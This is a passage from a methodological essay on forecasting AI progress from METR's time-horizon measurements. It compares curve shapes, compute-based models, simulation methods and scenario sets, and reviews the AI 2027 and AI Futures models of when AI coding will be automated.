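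This favours a break in the trend over continuous acceleration, but not by much. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, and a six-month test can hardly separate them from a straight line, since a c of 0.5 lengthens the horizon by only 6% in that time. The same c lengthens it by a factor of 2.7 over two years and about 500 over five years. METR's measurement errors are around a factor of two, so telling the curves apart could take about two years of new results on a reliable suite.

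A break and an acceleration look similar in past data but produce different simulation results. After a break, growth continues exponentially at the new rate. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave this as his low-confidence best guess, with a doubling time of about four months. He also called fitting piecewise lines to 10 or 15 data points "pretty sketchy".

Noise in the newest measurements makes the problem worse. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend at 50% success and about on it at 80%. Modellers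 should not build an upward bend into the curve if it appears only in the last point or two.

### The case for a plateau

METR explains on its tracker that it leaves out S-curves because their left side looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from February 2026, disputes METR's claim that the data show no sign of a slowdown. It makes two separate fits to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and their dates are easy to confuse.

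The first fit is a single S-curve for the horizon in minutes, not its logarithm. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per day starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The paper itself calls this comparison unfair. METR fitted its line to logarithms, and squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 20-minute error counts as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds.

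An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so with an inflection in June 2025 the horizon could double only once more. On METR's old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. On the new suite their horizons are 121 and 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of four to seven hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and in May it added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Both exceed these ceilings, so the single S-curve has failed.

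The second fit, the two-sigmoid model, separates a model's basic ability from its reasoning:

h = γ1 × b(T) × (1 + γ2 × r(T))

Here b and r are both S-curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. In this fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

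Measured horizons exceeded this forecast before the predicted plateau began. In February, Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of METR's long-run trend, so it was also well ahead of a curve that followed that trend. The evidence after July is less direct, because the 228-task suite cannot measure the newest models. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed by October, which is evidence against a plateau, but the finding covers one company and uses a different measure.

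The paper's mathematical argument also has a weakness. It proves that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points looks like rapid growth followed by a plateau. But the logarithm of an S-curve always bends downwards, so the logarithm of the product does too. The simplified model in the proof therefore cannot produce the faster growth in ln h since 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning factor stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to matter.

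If exponential growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, it ends when they stop. A simulation can represent this by making breakthroughs random events that each add a new S-curve. If they arrive on average once every three years, for example, about 37% of simulated runs have none in the first three years. Nobody has measured the arrival rate, but a modeller can state an assumed rate and vary it.

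### The case for ever-shorter doublings

The argument for superexponential growth is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth cannot reach by any date. An AGI, meaning a system that matches people across intellectual work, could complete tasks of any length that people can complete. Its success rate would never fall below 50% as tasks got longer, so its horizon would have no limit. Kwa and colleagues accept this in an appendix, and add that an infinite horizon does not mean unlimited capability. If AGI arrives, the curve therefore has to bend upwards from an exponential before then.

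METR's success curve shows how that could happen. Its 50% horizon is 2^(α / β) minutes, where α is the logit of success on a one-minute task and β is the steepness of the curve. With α at 5 and β at 0.6, the horizon is about 5 hours. If α stays the same and β falls to 0.5, the horizon is 17 hours. At a β of 0.3 it is more than 1,700 hours, and at zero it is infinite. A system whose success rate fell less as tasks got longer could therefore have a much longer horizon without being better at one-minute tasks.

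A common reason for expecting this, Todd reports, is that work taking several weeks requires planning and noticing and correcting errors, and a system that has learned these skills should be able to use them on work taking several months. But so far METR's data show little sign of a falling β, since curves with one β for all systems have predicted held-out results better than METR's original curves.

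Automated research could also produce the same shape. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon. METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some support. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check either claim because of Anthropic's redactions.

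The main reply is that none of this shows when the curve will bend. The horizon could grow exponentially for a decade before bending, and a five-year simulation would then be right to assume a constant doubling time. Forecasts are also extremely sensitive to how much the curve bends. If the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 43 months. If each takes 5% less, they need 86 months. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter of this kind, but the single-break fit and the failed attempt to estimate a date for an infinite horizon give little help in setting it.

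There is also evidence from outside benchmarks. In Naam's analysis of OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Growth may be slower than the benchmarks suggest, or the benchmarks may measure something different from research work.

### Driving the curve by compute

All the curves so far depend on the calendar, but time itself does not improve AI systems. Developers do, partly by spending more on compute for training and experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the date with the amount of compute. They start from two assumptions. The horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

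h = F(A × C)

and better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, E:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ

where λ and φ are positive constants. The A in the denominator means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. If algorithms improve very quickly, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows. If they improve slowly, the reverse happens. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of E, and the paper estimates that this takes months, not years.

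If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate gK, the growth rate of the horizon is

g = ε × (1 + λ/φ) × gK

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If ε is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The paper puts ε at 0.454, so ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the horizon. It also cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI. Together these give g = 0.89 × gK, roughly in line with the paper's finding that OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate.

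To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the algorithms the same. Log horizon rose almost linearly with log compute across about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

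The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If ε declines as compute grows, the delay for a 50% horizon of one week rises from two years to seven.

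A slowdown in spending is plausible because larger investments take longer to complete. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new advanced chip factory costing about $300 billion takes four to five years.

The delays depend on how fast the trend was before the slowdown, and the paper uses METR's older seven-month doubling time. Suppose that the growth rate halves at the start of 2028 and that the simulation starts from Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025. The delays are then:

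| Growth rate before 2028 | Delay to a working month | Delay to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 (METR's trend since 2019) | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.93 (METR's trend since 2023) | None | 1 year |

On the faster trend, the horizon reaches a working month before the slowdown begins.

The more serious problem is that horizons have not grown in step with compute. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts horizon growth at about ten times a year in 2024 and 2025, while compute kept growing at its usual three to four times a year. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning and estimates that two years at the faster pace left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. If that explanation is right, the link between compute and horizons can return once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, but the past ratio of horizon growth to compute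 growth will underestimate progress whenever another such method appears.

The equation also leaves out research labour, so it cannot produce an acceleration driven by AI systems doing research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff and find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation is of little use for a company where AI systems do much of the research. Infobae reports that METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The compute model therefore suits simulations in which AI contributes little to research, but is a poor guide to a laboratory like Anthropic's in late 2026.

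### Putting weights on the shapes

No analysis above picks out one curve, so a modeller has to assign a probability to each. Calculating these probabilities from the quality of the fit would make them far too confident. Under one common rule, which raises e to the power of the difference in predictive scores, the six-point gap in the LessWrong reanalysis would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1. But the score measures how well each curve fills gaps in past data, where other results on the same tasks and models make the missing ones easy to guess.

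The weights are therefore a judgement about the future, and the modeller should publish them with reasons. Their effect depends on the milestone. Suppose a modeller gives 40% to the exponential and 20% each to the quadratic, the power law and the saturating curve, and treats the intervals in the reanalysis as lopsided bell curves. The chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 is then about 70%, and the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is about 30%. If the exponential gets 60% and the two accelerating curves, the quadratic and the power law, get 10% each, the one-month figure hardly changes. The 125-year figure falls to about 15%, because it depends mostly on the weights.

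Each simulated run should draw one shape at the start and keep it, along with parameters fitted to that shape. Adding a positive c to the growth rate g from the straight-line fit would be a mistake, because the quadratic fit has its own growth rate at the starting date. The compute model can be one of the shapes, with the date and size of the slowdown drawn separately for each run.

If a simulation includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, the modeller should reduce the weight on superexponential curves or remove them, because the loop already produces part of the acceleration they describe. An upward bend in past data may also come partly from that feedback. A modeller who keeps both the loop and the curves has to say what the curves represent that the loop does not, such as better planning on long tasks.

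## Combining the distributions into scenarios

### One simulation from start to finish

The simplest complete simulation extends METR's January 2026 figures for two years along a straight line on a log scale. It starts in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, and a σ of 0.37 for the measurement error. The growth rate g is centred on 1.93, METR's rate for models released since 2023, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to match METR's interval of 1.57 to 2.36. Using METR's later correction of the 320 minutes would lower every result by about 8%.

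In each run, the program draws a starting level from the log-normal distribution and a value of g from a bell curve, then multiplies the starting level by e^(2g). A log-normal distribution for g would give nearly the same results at this spread, but a bell curve allows an exact check. If the two draws are independent,

variance of ln h(T) = σ0² + T² × σg²

where σ0 is the σ of the starting level and σg the standard deviation of g. After two years the variance is 0.137 + 0.160 = 0.297, so σ is 0.545. The median horizon is 5.33 × e^3.86, or 253 hours, and the 95% range is 87 to 737 hours. A program with 10,000 runs should usually come within about 3% of these three numbers. A larger difference suggests a mistake in the code.

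The starting level accounts for 46% of the variance after two years and the growth rate for 54%. The variance from the growth rate increases with the square of time, so after five years it would account for 88% of the total. By November 2027, 78% of the runs have passed a working month (167 hours), and fewer than one in 10,000 have passed a working year (2,000 hours).

### Mixing windows and shapes

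The 95% range of 87 to 737 hours is too narrow because it relies on a single trend report. From the same starting level, METR's growth rates since 2019 (1.29) and since 2024 (2.86) give medians of 70 and 1,600 hours after two years, both outside that range.

Published projections have the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* extrapolates the trends from two periods separately. The trend since 2023 reaches a working month in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2028, nine months after that range ends.

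The second row of the table below uses the mixture of windows suggested earlier, with half of the runs on the 2023 window and a quarter on each of the others.

The shape of the curve can vary in the same way. In the last row of the table, g stays constant for both years in half of the runs. After the first year, it falls by half in a quarter of the runs and rises by half in the remaining quarter. The change comes after the starting date because the fitted g already describes past growth, including any past acceleration.

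| Simulation | Median, November 2027 | 95% range | Runs past a working month | Runs past a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 window, constant g | 253 hours | 87 to 737 hours | 78% | Under 0.01% |
| Three windows, constant g | 250 hours | 41 to 9,300 hours | 62% | 11% |
| Three windows, three shapes | 230 hours | 31 to 16,000 hours | 59% | 12% |

The median barely moves, but adding the windows raises the ratio between the ends of the range from about 8 to more than 200, and adding the shapes as well raises it to about 500. The shapes matter less than the windows because a change of pace in the second year has only a year to take effect. Over five years, the shapes would matter much more.

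The top of the range depends heavily on the σ of 0.20 for the 2024 window, which is a guess. Lowering it to 0.10 reduces the upper end for three windows from 9,300 hours to 4,100, but the share of runs past a working year falls only from 11% to 10%. Shares at fixed milestones are therefore safer to publish than extreme percentiles.

### Inputs that move together

The variance formula assumes that the starting level and the growth rate g are independent, but Opus 4.5's result sets the starting level and is also the last point on the trend line used to estimate g. If METR's sample of tasks happened to suit Opus 4.5, the simulation starts too high and grows too fast.

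In the six-model fit shown earlier, raising Opus 4.5's ln h by one standard deviation (0.37) raises g by 0.07. Dividing 0.07 by g's standard deviation of 0.20 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.35 between the two errors. The variance then has a third term:

variance of ln h(T) = σ0² + T² × σg² + 2 × T × ρ × σ0 × σg

For the 2023 window, this raises σ after two years from 0.545 to 0.63 and widens the 95% range from 87–737 hours to 73–874 hours. METR's own fit uses 11 models, so its last point probably has less influence and ρ is probably lower.

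To simulate the correlation, a modeller can reuse the random number z0 that sets the starting level:

g = 1.93 + 0.20 × (ρ × z0 + √(1 − ρ²) × z1)

where z1 is a new draw from a standard bell curve. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model makes the simulation less dependent on one lucky result. In the six-model fit, the line's value for November 2025 is 310 minutes, so the choice hardly matters there. It would matter more after a surprising release.

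Claude Opus 4.6 was such a release. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter by akimakimov, reports that METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 130.8 days in January to 122.6 days after the February 2026 update that added the model. This raises g from 1.93 to 2.06, which alone makes the horizon 30% longer after two years. A modeller who also moved the starting level to Opus 4.6 would have raised the forecast twice because of one model. The newsletter also mentions a change in METR's method, so adding the model may not have caused the whole shift.

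The choice of task suite also affects both the starting horizon and g. With the old suite, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes and g since 2023 is 1.53, so the median horizon in November 2027 is 103 hours instead of 253.

Resampling METR's public data, as suggested earlier for the 50% and 80% horizons, can also capture these links. In each round, the modeller uses the same resampled tasks for every model, refits the trend line along with the horizons, and stores the last horizon and the slope as a pair. Each simulated run then draws one of the stored pairs.

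The window and the shape can also be linked. If reinforcement learning caused the fast growth since 2024, and that source of growth is running out, then runs that use the 2024 window should slow down more often than other runs. Suppose g halves after a year in three-quarters of the runs that use the 2024 window and stays constant in the rest. The share of all runs past a working year by November 2027 then falls from 12% to about 5%. A modeller who draws windows and shapes independently assumes that the fastest pace is as likely to last as the slowest.

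### Turning runs into named scenarios

Most readers of a simulation want a few named scenarios, such as "slow", "central" and "fast". The easiest way to define them is to label percentile bands, for example by calling the top tenth of outcomes "fast".

Different runs form the edge of a band at different dates, so the edge is not itself a possible course of events. In the simulation with only the 2023 window, the upper edge of the 95% band rises from 11 hours at the start to 737 hours after two years. Its doubling time shortens from 131 to 114 days over that period, although every run doubles at a constant pace. The edge accelerates because runs with a high starting level form it early on and runs with a high growth rate form it later.

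A fast scenario should therefore be an actual run, or the most likely path to a chosen result. For the 737-hour result, the most likely path has a starting level of 8.7 hours and a g of 2.22. That starting level is at the 91st percentile rather than the edge of the band, because a fairly high start combined with fairly fast growth is more likely than an extreme value of either.

Scenarios can also group runs that share a condition. In the simulation with three windows and three shapes, the runs fall into these groups:

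| Condition | Share of runs | Median, November 2027 | Runs past a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate halves after a year | 25% | 95 hours | 30% |
| Growth rate stays constant | 50% | 250 hours | 62% |
| Growth rate rises by half after a year | 25% | 650 hours | 82% |

The groups overlap widely. A run in which growth halves can still end above the median of the constant-growth group if it starts from a high level or uses the 2024 window. But each group has a cause people can watch for, such as a fall in spending on compute. Groups can also be defined by ranges of a continuous input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sorts its runs by how fast AI research output per unit of compute improves. A self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress occurs in none of the slowest fifth of runs and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

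Conditions can separate worlds that have the same public horizon. Suppose g stays at 1.93 but developers come to hold back each new model for six months. The best public model in November 2027 then has a median horizon of 96 hours. The median is also 96 hours if there is no delay but growth halves in the second year. In the first world, however, the laboratories already have systems with a median horizon of 253 hours. Grouping runs by the public horizon would put both worlds in the same scenario, although they require different plans.

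Stress cases cover possibilities that the fitted distributions nearly or completely exclude. One example is a plateau at 16 hours, the level METR reported as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. In the widest simulation above, only about one run in 1,000 ends that low. For faster growth, a modeller could set g at 5.4 for the second year, the extreme rate calculated earlier from METR's Anthropic findings. With the 2023 rate in the first year, the horizon after two years would be about 8,100 hours, or four working years.

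The modeller sets the values in a stress case by hand, so the case has no share of runs and should appear separately from the percentiles. It shows whether a plan would still work under those values. If the modeller comes to think a stress case is likely, it should be included in the mixture with a weight.

### When a share of runs is a probability

About 2% of runs are past a working month by November 2027 if every run uses the 2019 window, and 99% are if every run uses the 2024 window. The mixture's 62% depends on its weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter. If a modeller chose those weights only to cover the range of published estimates, the 62% is a result of the simulation's design, not an estimate of how likely the event is.

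The share becomes the modeller's probability only if the weights reflect what the modeller believes. In that case, giving the 2023 window twice the weight of the 2019 window means believing that the 2023 pace is twice as likely to continue. Modellers do not always treat their results this way. Epoch AI defined the probability in a 2023 forecasting model as a percentage of runs, but warned that the results were not its authors' all-things-considered view.

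Even sincere weights leave nothing for possibilities the modeller didn't think of, because the weights on the listed ones already add up to 100%. One remedy is to reserve some weight for everything else. If the modeller reserves 10% and does not say what happens in those cases, the 59% in the widest simulation becomes a range from 53% to 63%. The range allows for the missing possibilities, but it still depends on the modeller's guess of 10%.

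### Scenario sets made without a simulation

Governments and research groups also publish scenarios that do not come from simulated runs. One example is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers. As quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the report describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for instance because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

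Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, also presents four scenarios based on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The two sets are therefore not independent, so agreement between them should not make a modeller more confident in either.

The OECD scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views. Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios mainly from a literature review and expert interviews, and used METR's data to make them concrete. They started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and METR's older doubling time of seven months, and gave each scenario a rule for later doublings.

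The table shows the results for software tasks at a 50% success rate. For comparison, the last column shows the results of applying the same rules to the inputs of the worked simulation, 5.3 hours and a doubling time of 131 days.

| Scenario | Rule | OECD paper, mid-2030 | Same rule with newer inputs, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Plateau at twice the starting level | 4 hours | 11 hours |
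| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 70 hours |
| Progress continues | Constant doubling time | 24 days | 253 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | 1,150 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues treat a month as 43,830 minutes, so their days have 24 hours. Their 24 days are 576 hours of work, about three and a half working months. They don't extrapolate beyond one month because they think the measure stops being useful at that point.

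Newer results have already overtaken part of the set, since the paper uses information only up to October 2025. Opus 4.5, released a month later, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same METR suite, more than twice GPT-5's. It had passed the plateau in the "stalls" scenario before the paper came out in February 2026. With the 2023 growth rate, the worked simulation reaches the 576-hour horizon of the "progress continues" scenario in spring 2028, two years earlier than in the paper. The labels are still useful, but the numbers need to be recalculated from current data before reuse.

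With the newer inputs, the slowing and accelerating rules give 70 and 1,150 hours, close to the 70 and 1,600 hours from METR's slowest and fastest windows. A modeller could use the four rules as scenario shapes in a simulation, but would have to get the weights from elsewhere, because Hobbs and colleagues consider the future too uncertain to assign probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected an outcome in line with "slows" or "continues", but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also call their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the accelerated scenario would occur in 2027 if each doubling were shortened by 30%, and in 2034 if it were shortened by 3%.

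The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. They range from slowing progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science wants officials across government to use them as a shared baseline for testing policies, but warns that they are not predictions and that the future may combine elements of several. They work like the stress cases described above, so assigning each a 20% probability would be a mistake.

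*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a more systematic method to build five scenarios. It combines expert consultation with morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertain factors and the possible states of each, then looking for combinations that fit together. A simulation modeller can do the same with three windows, three shapes and two release policies, checking which of the 18 combinations make sense to find dependencies between the inputs before assigning weights.

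These sets can also describe differences that a time horizon does not measure. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, including memory, social interaction and physical manipulation, and describe variants in which some abilities lag behind. In one, AI systems reason and create well but cannot reliably learn anything new after training. In another, they handle digital work but make little progress with physical tasks. The benchmark trends in the paper also differ, with doubling times of seven months for software tasks and 20 months for driving without human intervention. A simulation with only the software horizon gives the same output for all these variants. To distinguish them, the modeller would need a separate starting level and growth rate for each ability, and an estimate of how strongly progress in the different abilities is correlated.

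## Three simulations of AI research automation and their benchmark inputs

The simulations described so far output a time horizon. Three published models go further, forecasting when AI systems will take over AI research or whether that research will then speed itself up. The AI Futures Project built its model around METR's trend. Thomas Kwa of METR deliberately left the trend out of his. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, included it and found that it made almost no difference to his result.

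### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published its first model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model's target was a "superhuman coder", an AI system as productive as an AI company would be if it had 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best programmer and working 30 times as fast.

The simpler of its two versions extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes until it reached the length a superhuman coder would need. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put that length at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The first doubling took a median of 4.5 months. In about 40% of runs the doubling time then stayed constant, and in another 40% each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. All the runs also included a speed-up from better AI helping with the research.

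In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One objection was to the 10% rule, under which the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting level. When someone ran the simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model used fixed values, with no uncertainty, for both the 10% and the starting horizon, even though the 10% had a large effect on the result.

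titotal also ran the assumed speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The model's other version began with the date on which AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation code did not use that curve. It used dates that the forecasters had set by hand.

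The reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, disagrees with most of these criticisms but concedes a few mistakes. According to the *Response*, fixing the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved the median for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, with Lifland's parameters. The wait, counted from the model's publication, roughly doubled from 28 months to 55. This supports the complaint that modelling choices, not METR's data, largely determined the original date, though neither the correction nor titotal's critique rules out a superhuman coder in 2027.

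### How the AI Futures Model uses METR's trend

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new one, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Under a later definition, a company with an automated coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

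The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It uses METR's trend as the yardstick, in three steps.

1. METR's results give the present 80% horizon and its present doubling time.
2. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder would have. The trend then converts this horizon into an amount of effective compute.
3. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, and the automated coder arrives when the total reaches the required amount.

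In the third step, effective compute grows through larger training runs and through research. Research output depends on human staff, compute for experiments and how much coding AI systems can do. Growth can slow if investment or hiring slows, and can accelerate as AI does more of the coding. METR's trend affects the simulation only up to the automated coder. After that, the speed of progress depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which METR's suite doesn't measure.

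With median parameter values, the AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings sped up and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
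| Counting the compute that experiments need | About 1 year |
| Updated parameter estimates | About 1 year |

The first row corrects two errors in the old model. The model left out diminishing returns to research, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI systems would help on the way to the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. More than half of the last row comes from METR's 80% horizons, which had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied.

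The result also depends on whose parameters the model uses. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he added a year. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers mistook the default output on the model's website, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's forecast.

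### The difficulty factor

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by Kwa's count in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). Kwa estimates that changing just one of them, the difficulty factor for each further doubling of the horizon, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why it has so much influence. Let D be the present doubling time and n the number of doublings still needed, and let each doubling take d times as long as the one before. Then

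time to the target = D × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

If d is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the time is D × n. If d is below 1, growth is superexponential.

The table uses the December 2025 median of 5.5 months for D. It starts in November 2025 from an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, the METR figure mentioned earlier for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. The first target, a working month, is 7.9 doublings away. The second is 18.4 doublings away, at 125 working years, the horizon linked to the automated coder in the earlier comparison of curves.

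| Difficulty factor d | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| 0.90 | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 0.95 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.00 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2034 |
| 1.05 | Early 2030 | Spring 2039 |
| 1.10 | Early 2031 | Late 2047 |

The calculation leaves out the speed-up from AI research and any slowdown in compute, so the dates are useful only as a guide to their spread. The right-hand column still covers nearly the same range that Kwa reports for the full model. Raising d from 0.95 to 1.05 delays the 125-year horizon by almost eight years. As the comparison of curves showed, METR's data are not enough to determine whether d is above or below 1, let alone to estimate it to the nearest 0.05.

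The effect of the target also depends on the difficulty factor, d. Choosing a working month instead of 125 years brings the date forward by 16 months if d is 0.9, and by almost five years if d is 1. Kokotajlo was unsure about the target too, and asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. When he ran the full model with a pure exponential and his other parameters unchanged, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with his preferred superexponential. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential run gave 2030.

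### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised the model's inputs twice in 2026. In April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, it switched to METR's newer task suite, added three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to the 4 and 4.5 months mentioned earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the simplified calculation with d at 0.9, cutting the doubling time to 4 months brings the 125-year horizon forward by about a year, so the faster trend could account for most of the change.

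The August revision was more fundamental. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two weaknesses of the time horizon as a yardstick. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and possibly no finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The time horizon is now one of three yardsticks, alongside company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies). Each forecaster weights the three, and uplift gets the most weight.

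A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time to the target = D × log2((U* − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Here U0 is the present uplift, U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U0, 20 for U* and 5 months for D. These values give a gap of 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

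The choice of endpoint matters much less here than it does for the horizon. Replacing an uplift of 20 for an automated coder with the full model's median of 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which would bring the date forward by eight months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. With 1.2, the automated coder arrives a year later than in Kokotajlo's version, and with 1.04 almost two years later. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff estimates are probably too high, since an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

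Switching to uplift thus replaces uncertainty about the far future with uncertainty about the present, which better studies could reduce. Such studies could also measure the doubling time, which now rests largely on staff surveys. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling every two months. The update lengthens this to about 3.5 months, because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues.

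Kokotajlo found it striking that all three yardsticks gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. According to the update, they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

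The revised model still uses public benchmarks, but in a different way. It now expresses capability on Epoch's index, with a current value of 161 and a current growth rate of 15 points a year, and its revenue method relies on revenue having grown tenfold for every 15-point gain. The forecast dates are also now conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments or companies.

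### Kwa's model without a time horizon

Kwa built his model in about 15 hours, after summarising the AI Futures Model and finding it very complex. He gives two reasons for leaving out the horizon. He does not think the time horizon is defined well enough to determine the difficulty factor, and he thinks that rough estimates of more direct measures, such as uplift, give much narrower ranges. His model has eight parameters and two main equations:

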